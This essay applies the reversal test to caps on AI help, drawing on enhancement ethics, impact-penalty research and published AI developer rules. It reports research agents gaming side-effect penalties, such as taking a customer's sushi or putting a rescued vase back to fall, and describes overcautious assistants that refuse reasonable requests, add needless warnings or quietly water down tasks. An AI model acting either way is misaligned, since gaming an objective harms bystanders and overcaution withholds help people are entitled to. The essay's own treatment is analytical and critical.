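# The Reversal Test Applied to Caps on AI Help: Principled Caution or Status Quo Bias?

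## What the reversal test is and what a cap on AI help means

The reversal test checks whether a moral judgment rests on status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for keeping things as they are. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised it in *The Reversal Test* (2006) for the debate over human enhancement, the use of technology to raise people's intelligence, health or other capacities above their usual levels. When people think that raising some quantity would be bad, we ask them whether lowering it would be good. If they reject that too, they need to give a reason for thinking that the present amount is about right. The same question applies to a newer dispute over how much good artificial intelligence should be allowed to do.

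Suppose an AI could safely add thirty healthy years to the average life, about as much as life expectancy in the United States rose over the twentieth century. One person wants everybody to have all thirty years, and another wants the AI to stop at three. The second person thinks three more healthy years would be good for people but thirty would be too many, even with no risk that the treatment fails or the AI slips out of control.

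Nobody has yet shown that any therapy extends healthy human life, but researchers are now using AI to look for one. In September 2026 the biotechnology company Insilico Medicine published an analysis of rentosertib, a drug it had designed with AI to treat a deadly lung disease. Patients who took the drug scored younger on six "ageing clocks", models that estimate the body's age from chemical changes in the blood, while patients on a placebo changed little. As International Business Times reported in *Can AI Help Reverse Aging?*, the analysis drew on only 42 of the trial's 71 patients, and scientists still dispute whether a better reading on a clock means a longer life. The company's founder, Alex Zhavoronkov, was already discussing what would follow "if you manage to add 3 years to everyone's life". Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects much more, and predicted in a 2024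 essay that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. Fortune reported in *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) that scientists at leading laboratories already use the company's AI agents for analysis that can otherwise stretch a project over years.

### What counts as a cap

A cap on AI help is a limit, set below what an AI could achieve, on how much it may improve people's lives or how hard it may try. The three-year limit caps the improvement. An instruction to a research AI to stop searching once it has found a treatment worth three years would cap its effort. This resembles what decision theorists call satisficing, which means aiming for an outcome that is good enough instead of the best available. A cap withholds a benefit that is already available, so a rule that keeps a drug off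 the market until it has passed its trials does not count as one, because nobody yet knows how to deliver the drug's benefit safely.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar defends a cap on enhancement. He has argued for years that people should welcome some enhancement and refuse a great deal of it. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, reports Agar's view that enhancement mostly does people good, though they can overdo it. Agar endorses moderate enhancement, which takes an ability to a level within or close to what is currently possible for humans, and rejects radical enhancement, which goes far past that level. His markers for the upper end of the human range include Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's sprinting and the 122 years that Jeanne Calment lived. The publisher of Agar's *Truly Human Enhancement* summarises him as arguing that many objections to enhancement are better read as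 objections to its degree.

Agar's limit is much more generous than the three-year cap. Global life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 years, so thirty more would bring the average to about 103, well short of Calment's age. A person already on course for 110 would reach 140, older than anyone on record, and Agar might begin to object there. So people can agree that there can be too much help and still disagree widely about where the limit should be. The reversal test is useful in that disagreement because each proposed limit needs its own reason.

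### Bostrom and Ord's example

Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as "an inappropriate (irrational) preference for an option because it preserves the status quo". A person who keeps her old job because it pays better doesn't have this bias, since her reason is the pay. A person who prefers her chipped mug partly because it is hers need not be irrational either, if she has grown fond of it. Bostrom and Ord set such cases aside and focus on a mistake in ethical judgment, where someone rates one state of the world above another only because it already exists. They suspect the bias affects ethics too because psychologists have found signs of it in many experiments on choice.

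Their main example is intelligence. Many critics have held that even a medically safe and affordable way to make people cleverer would have bad consequences on balance. People might grow bored more quickly, compete harder or invent worse weapons, and the enhanced might oppress everyone else. Some critics doubt that there would be any benefit at all, because an advantage shared by all is no advantage. Supporters find this puzzling, given that almost everyone approves of education, and are tempted to blame a dislike of the new. But the critics can accuse the supporters of a weakness for novelty in return. Evidence is unlikely to settle the matter, because nobody can predict the long-run effects of a cleverer population, and even with a complete list of them, people would still disagree about whether they were good. Both camps therefore rely on intuition, so it is worth knowing whether something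 has distorted it.

Bostrom and Ord reverse the proposal to raise intelligence and ask, "Would using some method of safely lowering intelligence have net good consequences?" They expect most people who oppose raising intelligence to oppose this too. Such a person thinks that a somewhat cleverer population would be worse off and that a somewhat duller one would be too, which implies that the present level of human intelligence is better than the levels on either side of it. One can fairly ask what supports that claim. A good answer settles the matter, but if she has none, the suspicion grows that she favours the present level because it is the present level.

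The reversal test applies to any parameter, meaning a quantity that can go up or down, such as average intelligence or years of healthy life. If someone thinks that changing a parameter in one direction would have bad overall consequences, the test is to consider changing it in the opposite direction. If they think that would also be bad overall, they have to explain why no change to the parameter would improve matters. If they cannot, there is reason to suspect them of status quo bias. Bostrom and Ord apply the same reasoning to health. They ask anyone who denies that longer healthy lives would be good whether shorter ones would be, and if not, why the current length would be optimal.

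### Why refusing both directions needs a reason

A graph can illustrate the test, with the parameter on the horizontal axis and the goodness of the consequences on the vertical axis. The line will probably rise and fall, perhaps several times. A local optimum is a value from which small changes in either direction make things worse, which on the graph is the top of a hill. In symbols, if G(x) is how good the consequences are when the parameter is x, then the present value p is a local optimum when G(p + h) and G(p − h) are both lower than G(p) for every small step h. Someone who rejects both a small rise and a small fall in the parameter is committed to the claim that its present value is a local optimum.

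On a graph of how good the outcome is at each value of a parameter, few points are peaks. Almost everywhere else the curve slopes, so a small increase in the parameter would help where the curve is rising, and a small decrease would help where it is falling. If nothing has steered the parameter towards its best value, it would be quite a coincidence for its present value to be one of the few that a small change in either direction would not improve.

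The argument depends on nothing having already steered the value towards its optimum, and sometimes a process has. Bostrom and Ord grant that the human heart's size relative to the body is probably close to a local optimum, because natural selection would have weeded out hearts that were much too large or too small. They deny that the same is true of intelligence. A bigger brain once needed energy that people could not spare, and the width of the birth canal limited the size of a newborn's head, but plentiful food and caesarean sections have loosened both constraints. More fundamentally, natural selection favours whatever helps an organism leave descendants, whether or not it makes the organism's life go well. This last reply applies to life span with little change. Declining at a certain age may help people's genes spread, but that is no evidence that the age is the best one for the people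 themselves.

### What the test can and cannot settle

The test only shifts the burden of proof, so a person can reject change in both directions and be right. Bostrom and Ord give the example of a treatment that would make everybody four inches taller. Clothes, buildings and vehicles fit people of the present height, and replacing them would cost money with no obvious benefit, so it is reasonable to leave height alone. A person can also avoid the burden by accepting the reverse proposal. The philosopher Michael Sandel opposes genetic enhancement partly because he thinks parents should be open to what they did not choose in a child. He appears to hold that parents already have too much influence over what their children are like and would therefore welcome their having less. Bostrom and Ord allow that his view may pass the test.

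They go further at one point. If a person's considered judgment changes once she has faced the reverse question, they infer that bias had affected her earlier judgment. This seems a little hasty, because the question might have reminded her of a benefit she had overlooked, such as the diseases that cleverer scientists could cure, and forgetting a benefit is a different error from favouring the present. The test also cannot catch a bias towards novelty, since a person who welcomes the increase and rejects the decrease passes even if that bias is her only reason for both answers.

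Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that the test's verdict is less definite when the proposed change is very large, because a wide interval is more likely than a narrow one to contain an optimum. It would not be surprising if the best length of life lay somewhere between the present average and thirty years beyond it, so a person who accepts three more years but refuses thirty has so far said nothing odd. The test puts more pressure on her position when the steps are small, such as from three years to two or four. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, would restrict the test further, arguing that it is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord suppose and that they missed one way of meeting the burden of proof.

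Finally, the test concerns only consequences. Bostrom and Ord ask whether the long-term results of enhancement would be good on balance, and leave open whether there are moral constraints on how anyone may bring those results about. Someone can object that an AI has no business altering people's bodies without their consent, however good the results would be, and asking whether a shorter life would be better does not answer that objection. But many objections of principle include a claim about consequences, and Bostrom and Ord think the test can check that part. If the complaint is that AI would give one generation too much control over the next, for instance, it is fair to ask whether it would be better for people to have somewhat less control than they have now.

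### A cap slightly above the present

Caps do not fit the test quite as neatly as intelligence does. Bostrom and Ord's opponent rejects any increase in intelligence, so she is defending the present level. The defender of the three-year cap wants people to live longer than they do now, and she would oppose shortening their lives. Asking her only whether lives should be longer or shorter reveals no status quo bias, because she never claimed that the present life span was best.

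She claims that three extra years is the right place to stop, so the parameter to vary is the height of the cap. If she thinks both four years and two would be worse, she is treating three as the optimum and needs to explain why. Three is very close to the status quo, meaning the parameter's current value. This naturally raises the suspicion that she started from life as it is, allowed a modest improvement, and stopped when the result began to look unfamiliar.

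Rough arithmetic shows how large the coincidence would be. Suppose we knew only that the best number of extra years lay between zero and thirty, with every value equally likely. The chance of its falling within the first three would be one in ten. The range could be far wider. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) calculates that if medicine held everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, life expectancy would be around 1,400 years. The average person now has about 40 years left, and three years is about one part in 450 of the difference. Nobody really knows so little that they should treat every value as equally likely, and these numbers do not show that the cap is too low, but they do indicate how strong a reason for it must be.

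Agar's line has a similar weakness because what is "currently possible" changes over time. The reviewer of *Truly Human Enhancement* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that computers have extended human intellectual powers far beyond anything possible at the end of the eighteenth century, and wonders whether someone with Agar's views at that time could have justifiably condemned them. If not, distance from present abilities is a poor guide to how much enhancement is too much.

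Still, a cap's closeness to the status quo doesn't prove bias, because some things do get worse with distance from the present. Pensions and careers fit lives of roughly the current length, and predictions about a society of 76-year lives are safer than predictions about one of 103. A defender who argues from facts like these has what we can call a symmetry-breaking reason, which is a reason other than closeness to the status quo why both raising and lowering the cap would be worse. She then has to show that this reason supports stopping at about three years and not at ten or twenty. To find out whether a given cap has such support, one states the cap and the status quo it starts from, asks whether the cap should be lower, and checks whether people's judgments just follow the status quo. One then weighs the reasons for stopping there and runs a stricter two-stage version, called the double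 reversal test, before reading the result.

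## Stating the cap and the status quo it is measured from

"AI should help people only modestly" is too vague for the reversal test because it gives no amount to raise or lower. The three-year limit on extra healthy life is more precise but still ambiguous. It could mean that nobody gains more than three years, or that the average rises by three, in which case a tenth of the population could gain thirty years each and everyone else nothing. It is also unclear whether years gained from ordinary medicine count towards the three. A defender of the cap has to settle these matters before anyone can sensibly ask whether it should be higher or lower.

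### What the cap limits

A cap on outcomes limits how well off people end up, regardless of the cause. It might limit average life expectancy to 76, three years above today's 73. A cap on the AI's contribution limits only the difference the AI makes, so people could live past 76 if human researchers got them there. A cap can also limit the AI's effort, meaning how hard it optimises, or the areas in which it may act, for instance by letting it treat heart disease but not slow ageing.

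The same person may accept one of these and reject another. A nurse who thinks people should live as long as they can in good health, for example, would reject a cap on outcomes. But laboratories judge anti-ageing drugs partly by "ageing clocks", and she worries that an AI searching exhaustively for the best clock reading would find a drug that improves the reading without helping the patient. So she wants the AI to test a limited number of compounds and then stop. If that limited search found a treatment that added thirty years to people's lives, she would want everybody to have it.

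An AI with a modest goal may still make an extreme effort to achieve it. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates this with an AI that scores 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car adds nothing to the score in itself, but the AI can never be quite certain that the first is pink, and a 0.9999 chance of success is better than a 0.999 chance. It could therefore go on painting cars indefinitely to raise the probability that at least one is pink. An AI with a target of three extra years could make a similar effort to be surer of reaching it.

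Reasons for one cap therefore don't automatically support another. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) call for a principled limit on how hard developers optimise general-purpose AI. They argue that training never produces a system that perfectly satisfies its objective, that no objective perfectly captures what its developers want, and that strong optimisation can turn these gaps into disasters. Their argument concerns optimisation effort, so someone who uses it to defend a three-year ceiling on outcomes still has to explain why a fourth year would make people worse off.

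The reversal test fits some caps better than others. Years of life and hours of computer search can be changed in small steps, so one can ask about slightly more and slightly less. A list of permitted areas has no such steps. One can still ask whether to add or remove an area, but the argument that few points on a curve are peaks does not apply.

### Two meanings of "status quo"

Bostrom and Ord point out that people think of the status quo either as the current value of a parameter or as whatever will happen if nobody intervenes. The two are the same only when nothing else is changing. If ordinary medicine is slowly lengthening lives, the average lifespan will rise past its current 73 years unless someone intervenes to hold it there.

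It can also be unclear which feature of the present matters. Nebel (2015) opens *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* with Coca-Cola's replacement of its old formula in 1985, and observes that a drinker's preference may depend more on the brand than on the taste. Similarly, a person who wants AI to leave life roughly as it is may have in mind how long people live or how long they spend in retirement, and both change if people live longer but retire at the same age.

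### How AI researchers chose a baseline

Designers of AI agents met the same problem when they tried to prevent accidental damage. An agent told to cross a room quickly may break a vase in its path if its instructions don't mention the vase. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) examined a remedy in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. At each step, the agent receives its reward for the task minus β × d, where d is how far the world has moved from some baseline and β is how heavily that distance counts. This is softer than a cap because a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty, as it should when the agent has to break eggs to make an omelette. But the designer still has to choose the baseline.

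If change is measured from the world as it was when the agent started, which is the obvious baseline, the agent may stop other people from changing things. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a toy sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent only has to reach another square, but under two of the three penalties it also took the dish off the belt, because the customer eating the sushi would change the world irreversibly. It scored 0 on a scale where 1 is ideal behaviour, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

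They also compared the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted. This solves the sushi problem, because the customer would have eaten anyway, but creates another problem. In a second toy world, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent rescued the vase, collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

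The baseline that worked best was stepwise inaction, which Alexander Turner and colleagues had introduced. It compares the current world with the one that would exist if the agent had taken all the same earlier actions but done nothing at the latest step. The agent is then penalized only once for moving the vase and gains nothing by putting it back.

However, doing nothing can also cause harm. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the example of an agent driving on a highway, where inaction probably means a crash. They also think that agents should sometimes undo their own actions. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it, in case the wind knocks over a vase inside. Under stepwise inaction, if the designers count delayed effects, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens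 the door, whether or not it then closes the door. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the field needs a new baseline.

Later researchers have kept much of the older framework. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compares the same three baselines and chooses stepwise inaction, partly because an agent that does nothing incurs no penalty under that baseline. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on Turner's approach but adjusts the weight of the penalty while the agent runs, which gives a formal guarantee about how often violations occur.

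### One cap, three ceilings

The same three-year cap is a very different policy under each of these baselines. Suppose average life expectancy is 73 today, human medicine adds one year per decade without AI, the AI always uses its full allowance, and people keep whatever they gain. The table gives the highest average the cap would permit.

| Years from now | Average without AI | Three years above today's level | Three years above the path without AI | Three years above inaction, reset each decade |
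|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74 | 76 | 77 | 77 |
| 20 | 75 | 76 | 78 | 81 |
| 30 | 76 | 76 | 79 | 85 |
| 40 | 77 | 76 | 80 | 89 |

If the cap is measured from today's level, the AI has nothing left to add after thirty years. After forty, somebody would have to take away a year that human medicine had provided, as the agent in the restaurant took away the sushi. If the cap is measured from the path without AI, it limits the AI's contribution. If the baseline resets each decade, the cap is a speed limit that allows four years' progress per decade, with no final ceiling.

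Which baseline gives the higher cap can also change. If drug-resistant infections would cut the average to 65 without AI, a cap of three years above today's level would still let the AI raise it to 76. A cap of three years above the path without AI would stop it at 68, five years below today's average, even though a remedy was available. This follows from one natural reading of a request for modest help, though I doubt that many people who make such a request have it in mind.

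"Without AI" is ambiguous. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) reviews several reference points, including an agent that takes no action, one that does no optimisation, and one that always hands the decision to a human, which Vanessa Kosoy proposed in 2021. The choice of reference point matters if AI has replaced human researchers. Switching the AI off would leave the laboratories empty, whereas handing the work back to people would still produce some cures. The AI's contribution looks larger when compared with empty laboratories, so it would reach its cap sooner.

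With so many baselines available, a person can reach almost any verdict by choosing the baseline afterwards. In *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, the contract specifies in advance which action counts as doing nothing in each situation, so that the operator cannot pick a convenient one after seeing the charge. People who apply the reversal test should likewise name their baseline before they ask the reverse question.

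### Agents that aim at a target

Some researchers have designed agents that aim for a set amount instead of as much as possible, which is roughly what a cap on outcomes would require. The research project SatisfIA calls such targets "aspirations". A satisficing agent, by contrast, aims for at least a certain amount and may go far beyond it. SatisfIA's simplest agent tries to make the expected (probability-weighted average) total of some quantity equal to a chosen value. The researchers prove that an agent with a correct model of the world can do this if and only if the value lies between the lowest and highest expected totals it can achieve.

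In one example, an agent goes to a market and buys either one or two packs of three apples. If its target is an expected total of four apples, it can buy two packs with probability one third and one pack otherwise, since (1/3 × 6) + (2/3 × 3) = 4. This meets the target exactly, but the agent always comes home with either three or six apples.

SatisfIA's researchers warn that an agent told to restore the pre-industrial climate might randomise between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect, with odds that give the right average temperature. Their algorithm therefore favours intermediate actions. For the same reason, a defender of the three-year cap should say whether it limits the expected gain or the actual one. A one-in-ten chance of thirty extra years for everyone, with no gain otherwise, would satisfy a cap on the expected gain, which is three years, but could exceed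 a cap on the actual gain.

In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) extend the idea to several quantities at once. For example, an agent might be asked to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. They study simplified worlds that have finitely many states and never return to an earlier one. In these worlds, their algorithm guarantees that the expected totals fall within the permitted range whenever possible. There are usually many ways to land inside a range but few ways to reach a maximum, so designers can make the agent choose more cautious actions and still stay within the range.

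That is a good reason to aim for a range, but it hardly affects where the range should be. An agent could just as well aim for 25 to 30 extra years as for two to three.

### Would the cap have moved?

Once the cap has a number and a baseline, we can ask where the number came from. Nebel suggests that a preference probably comes from status quo bias if the person would give it up on learning that the outcome she prefers is not the status quo. The defender of a cap prefers a level slightly above the status quo, so we need to adapt the question. In the adapted version, which we can call the anchoring check, we ask whether she would have set a higher cap if the present level had been higher, or a lower one if it had been lower.

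Suppose people lived to 63 on average instead of 73. If she would then put the limit at 66, and at 86 if the average were 83, her limit can't rest on a belief that 76 years is about the right length for a life. An American who in 1900 set the limit three years above the average would have refused most of the twentieth century's gain in life expectancy. If she would instead keep the limit at 76 whatever the average, her cap passes the check, but she has to accept that people in a world where the average is 83 live seven years too long.

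The check works for either meaning of "status quo". One can vary the present average, or leave it at 73 and suppose forecasters expect ordinary medicine to raise it to 83. If her cap moves in the second case, she is basing it on what she expects to happen rather than on the present average.

A cap can move for reasons other than bias. If her worry is that pensions and careers need time to adjust, her limit ought to move, because in a world of 83-year lives, pensions and careers would already fit that lifespan. But that worry supports a limit on the pace of change much better than a permanent cap. Her answers may also be unreliable because, as Nebel acknowledges, people are not always aware of what motivates their preferences. He also argues that favouring the status quo is sometimes rational, so a cap that fails the check may still be defensible.

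### Are people bundles of parameters?

All of this treats healthy years as a quantity that can be set higher or lower. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, rejects that way of thinking about people. He accuses Bostrom and Ord of viewing a human being as a collection of parameters, each of which is either at its optimum or not and can be optimised separately. He thinks this ignores the historical character of human life. He also accuses them of offering a false choice between believing that human nature cannot be improved and endorsing enhancement.

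The charge of a false choice seems mistaken, since Bostrom and Ord would leave average height alone without claiming that it is ideal. They also do not assume that intelligence is a single thing, and say that one could apply their argument to memory or verbal fluency separately. One can vary a single parameter and still consider the others. If longer lives would strain families or block young people's careers, those effects count among the consequences.

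Nordmann's point about isolation is harder to answer. If governments have set the retirement age to suit the present life span, then changing the life span alone could make things worse in either direction, even though raising both together would make them better. Someone who rejects both a longer and a shorter life might then be right about each, and not by coincidence, because society has adapted to the present life span. A defender of the test can ask about the combined change instead, but she then has to say which other things would adjust and how far.

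Nordmann also objects that Bostrom and Ord put the burden of proof on the wrong people. He says that those who warn about global warming have to produce evidence, whereas here the people who decline to prepare for a speculative future must justify themselves. This objection has some force against demands to plan for technologies that may never exist, but less against the defender of a cap, who wants to withhold a benefit that is already available. She has also treated life span as a parameter by choosing three years, so she can hardly object to being asked about two or four.

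## Asking whether the cap should be lower

To apply the test to the three-year cap, we imagine lowering it to two years, changing nothing else, and ask whether people would be better or worse off overall. Then we ask the same about raising it to four. Disputes about caps are usually about raising them, but it is just as important to ask about lowering them, because a person who worries about too much help may never have considered whether three years is already too much.

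"Change nothing else" means that the AI, the baseline and the people covered must be the same at two years as at four. If the questioner imagines a proven drug for the lower cap and an experimental one for the higher cap, the answers will partly reflect differences between the drugs. The effects of moving the cap itself, such as a strain on pensions, still count.

It also matters whether the cap changes for one person or for everybody. Bostrom and Ord point out in a footnote that when someone is at the average level of welfare, any change to her well-being makes society less equal. Suppose everyone is equally well off and receives three extra years, and an official proposes changing one woman's allowance. Two years would make her worse off than her neighbours and four would make her better off, so anyone who values equality has a reason to reject both changes, even without any preference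 for the status quo. That reason disappears when the official changes everybody's allowance together, so it can't support a cap that applies to all.

### What each answer means

The table sets out the main combinations of answers.

| Lowering the cap would make things | Raising the cap would make things | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | Worse | She owes a reason for stopping at this height |
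| Better | Worse | She passes the test at this height |
| Worse | Better | She has no objection to raising the cap |
| Worse | No different | She has no objection to raising it, though she sees no point in doing so |
| Better | Better | She thinks this height is worse than those on either side, which also needs explaining |

A person who rejects both raising and lowering the cap doesn't have to prove that three years is ideal. Nebel always cycles to a given place by the same route, even though it may not be the shortest, because working out a better one each time would take too much thought. A government could keep a three-year cap to avoid reopening the argument every year. That would be a good reason to keep the cap once it exists, but it would be an equally good reason to keep a ten-year cap, so it can't explain why anyone chose three.

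Other explanations carry less weight. Critics of status quo bias, as Nebel describes them, don't accept that an arrangement is better because it has lasted a long time or because people have already invested in it, or that a harm matters less when it results from doing nothing. The last point matters for caps because any harm from an AI that stops at three years comes from not acting. Someone who offers only these explanations may still have a sound reason that she can't put into words.

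Someone who would welcome a lower cap passes the test, but only for the cap she was asked about. Bostrom and Ord note that we can apply the test to each pair of policies in turn, so if she prefers two years to three, we can ask whether she would prefer one to two. If she stops at one, she owes a reason for stopping there. If she goes on to zero, she is defending the present length of life, and we can ask whether slightly shorter lives would be better still. Many people would not go that far, just as the US President's Council on Bioethics declined to wish for shorter lives. Her answer at three years was consistent, but she now faces the same difficulty at zero, where her preferred level is exactly the status quo.

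The same question is useful when the objection is about inequality. Suppose only rich people can afford the treatment, and someone opposes a fourth year for that reason. Would she also take away their third? Bostrom and Ord ask a similar question about reading, which only elites learned for much of history. They doubt it would have been better to teach nobody to read until everybody could be taught. Someone who would take away the third year passes the test, but she would probably have to oppose many existing medicines too.

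People who would accept a higher cap sometimes sound as if they oppose one. Someone who says "Three more years would be plenty" is satisfied with three but might prefer four. The claim that a fourth year would make no difference is also weaker than it sounds, because it sometimes rests on the idea that an advantage shared by everyone is no advantage. Anyone who reasons this way should be equally unconcerned about everyone losing the third year.

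She may answer instead that nobody can know what longer lives would do to society. Bostrom and Ord accept this, but point out that people marry and back major social reforms without knowing the long-run results. Her ignorance also means she can't tell whether a fourth year would be bad, and she needs to explain why it still leaves her confident that two years would be worse than three.

### The sign and strength of a judgment

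The table is based only on whether someone thinks a change would make things better or worse, not on how much. Someone who would be furious at losing the third year and only slightly uneasy about adding a fourth still rejects both changes and still needs to give a reason. Someone who thinks a lower cap would be a disaster and a higher one a minor improvement has no objection to raising it.

A simple formula shows how easy it is to confuse the two. Let the value of c added healthy years be ln(1 + c), where ln is the natural logarithm. With no added years the value is 0, and each further year adds value, but less than the year before. Economists call this diminishing returns, and it is a plausible assumption for many good things. Suppose the cap is five years, which leaves room to move it by three in either direction.

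- At a cap of 2 the value is ln 3, or about 1.10.
- At a cap of 5 the value is ln 6, or about 1.79.
- At a cap of 8 the value is ln 9, or about 2.20.

Lowering the cap from five to two therefore loses 0.69, while raising it from five to eight gains 0.41. The loss is about 1.7 times the gain, so a person with these values should work harder to prevent the cut than to win the increase. But she has no reason to oppose the increase, because it would still make people better off.

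Diminishing returns thus explain why lowering the cap seems to lose more than raising it would gain, but not why raising it would be bad. The slope of this curve, 1/(1 + c), shrinks as c grows but stays positive. For a cap of eight to be worse than a cap of five, something outside the formula, such as a risk that grows with each added year, would have to subtract more than 0.41. A defender of the cap therefore has to show that the next three years would do more harm than good. Showing that they would be worth less than the last three isn't enough, since they could still be worth having.

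Diminishing returns can't explain why someone would judge raising the cap much more harshly than lowering it. She must think that something goes wrong only above five years, and she can say what it is. If she fears that people would stop having children, for example, she can explain why eight extra years would have that effect when five did not.

The size of the step also helps distinguish diminishing returns from a dislike of losses. With one-year steps from a cap of five, the loss is 0.18 and the gain 0.15, so the loss is only about 1.2 times as large. With steps of a tenth of a year, the two are almost equal. But for someone who counts every loss double simply because it is a loss, the loss stays at least twice as large as the gain however small the step. So anyone who cites diminishing returns to defend a large gap between two tiny changes has given the wrong explanation. This check works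 better on written arguments than on gut reactions, because nobody has reliable intuitions about a tenth of a year.

### Mistakes in asking the question

A questioner can make almost any cap look sensible by comparing unequal steps. Under the same formula, cutting a five-year cap to zero loses 1.79, while adding one year gains 0.15. The loss is nearly twelve times the gain, mostly because the cut is five times as large as the increase.

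Whether lowering or raising the cap looks like the bigger change depends on whether we measure equal steps in years or in proportions. When we moved the five-year cap by three years each way, the loss from lowering it was larger than the gain from raising it. If we instead halve the cap to two and a half years and double it to ten, the loss is 0.54 and the gain is 0.61. Lowering the cap is a loss and raising it is a gain under both measures, which is a good reason to decide whether each change is a gain or a loss before comparing their sizes.

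The wording can also make one side sound like a loss and the other like a missed gain. Bostrom and Ord give the example of credit card companies, which lobbied to have the difference between cash and card prices called a "cash discount" rather than a "credit card surcharge". A customer pays the same either way, but presumably minds a surcharge more than a missed discount. Experiments on framing have found the same effect in other choices. Similarly, "the AI would take away a year" sounds worse than "the AI would not provide a fourth year". If nobody has had the treatment yet, a two-year cap takes nothing away from anyone. Compared with a four-year cap, it withholds two years, and a three-year cap withholds one.

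One remedy is to ask the person to choose between two, three and four years before anybody has received any. If people have already had the treatment, they may have planned their retirement around the third year, and losing it could disrupt those plans. The questioner should then also count the plans that a fourth year would upset.

A third mistake is to compare a certain loss with a risky gain. Suppose someone with a five-year cap refuses a coin toss that would lower it to two on heads and raise it to eight on tails. A two-year cap is worth 1.10 to her and an eight-year cap 2.20, so the toss is worth 1.65 on average, less than the 1.79 she already has. She is right to refuse, but she would be better off with eight years for certain, so her refusal is no evidence that she objects to eight. For a fair comparison, both changes should be certain or have the same chance of failing.

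If the risk comes with the higher cap, she is entitled to count it. But Bostrom and Ord argue that uncertainty favours the status quo only when the expected losses are larger than the expected gains, because surprises can be good as well as bad. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could have listed some dangers, but it could hardly have foreseen literature, music or most of what we would now count as the benefits. I would not put too much weight on this example, since it turned out well, but it does show that the calculation should include possible benefits as well as imagined dangers.

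The test is less conclusive for very large changes, as Bostrom and Ord concede. When the cap is low, a large increase may also have no matching decrease. Raising a three-year cap to thirty years adds 27 years, but lowering it by 27 would require the AI to shorten lives by 24 years, which would be a serious harm rather than a smaller amount of help. For a three-year cap, the largest increase that can be matched is to six years, paired with a decrease to zero.

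One can still get from three years to thirty by asking about one more year at a time. If thirty extra years would be worse than three, at least one of the 27 steps between them must make things worse, because the total change is the sum of the steps. The defender of the cap doesn't need to know which one, but she can't assume it is the first. If she expects trouble to begin around fifteen years, she has an argument for a cap near fifteen.

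Considering only small changes can also mislead. Suppose any change in life span would force expensive pension reform. A fourth year might not be worth the cost, while thirty years might be worth it many times over. A person could then be right to reject both two years and four, but wrong to conclude that three is better than thirty. On the earlier graph, three years would be a peak with a higher one farther away. Anyone defending a cap against a much larger benefit therefore has to compare the two directly, even though the verdict will be less definite.

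### How AI developers treat too little help

Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules for their AI models that bear on whether a cap should be lower. The rules mostly concern conversations and tasks, so they are more relevant to caps on an AI's effort than to caps on life span. Both companies treat too little help as a drawback.

Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe. They say that failing to help usually has a downside, though it is sometimes worth accepting. They consider excessive caution as real a risk as harm. Their examples of such caution include refusing a reasonable request because of a very unlikely danger, adding needless warnings, and doing a watered-down version of a task without telling the user why.

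In the proposed "dual newspaper test", a model imagines one reporter writing about harm done by AI assistants and another writing about preachy or paternalistic ones, and checks whether either would use its response as an example. Like the reversal test, this looks for mistakes in both directions. If the model imagined only the first reporter, it could always do better on the test by helping less.

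OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) aims to maximise users' freedom to use the company's models as they wish, as far as is safe and feasible. Under it, a model should refuse a request only when a rule or an instruction with higher authority requires it to. OpenAI gives refusing to tell a shopkeeper about common shoplifting methods as an example of a violation. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe later revisions in December 2025 and August 2026, which largely concern teenagers, and mention no change to the rule on refusals.

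Under rules like these, lowering a cap on effort counts as a loss unless it brings some compensating benefit. A company that accepts the rules therefore can't easily pass the reversal test by saying that less help would generally be better. If it also refused to raise the cap, it would need to give a reason.

The companies give reasons for limiting what their models do, but the reasons have little to do with the amount of good involved. Askell and Carlsmith generally rank safety and ethics above helpfulness when these conflict. They also want Claude to avoid encouraging reliance that a person would not endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but if she has said she wants to improve her programming, writing all the code for her may be the wrong kind of help.

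OpenAI forbids an agent to exceed the scope agreed with the user, even when doing so seems to be in the user's interest. It also forbids its models to take actions aimed directly at benefiting humanity unless someone has explicitly instructed them to. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that if the company trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be judging morality for everyone. This is an argument about who should decide. An agent that could do much better with a broader scope is supposed to tell the user and ask for approval, so the user can raise the limit. Nobody could raise a three-year cap this way if its defenders had ruled out a fourth year for everyone.

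The rule on scope also answers the reversal test well. OpenAI wants the scope to be narrow enough to prevent unpleasant surprises, but warns against making it so narrow that users have to confirm every trivial action, because they might then start approving everything out of habit. Too wide a scope and too narrow a scope cause different problems, and neither problem depends on how much freedom agents have now. A defender of the three-year cap similarly needs to explain what people would lose under a two-year cap and what would go wrong under a four-year cap.

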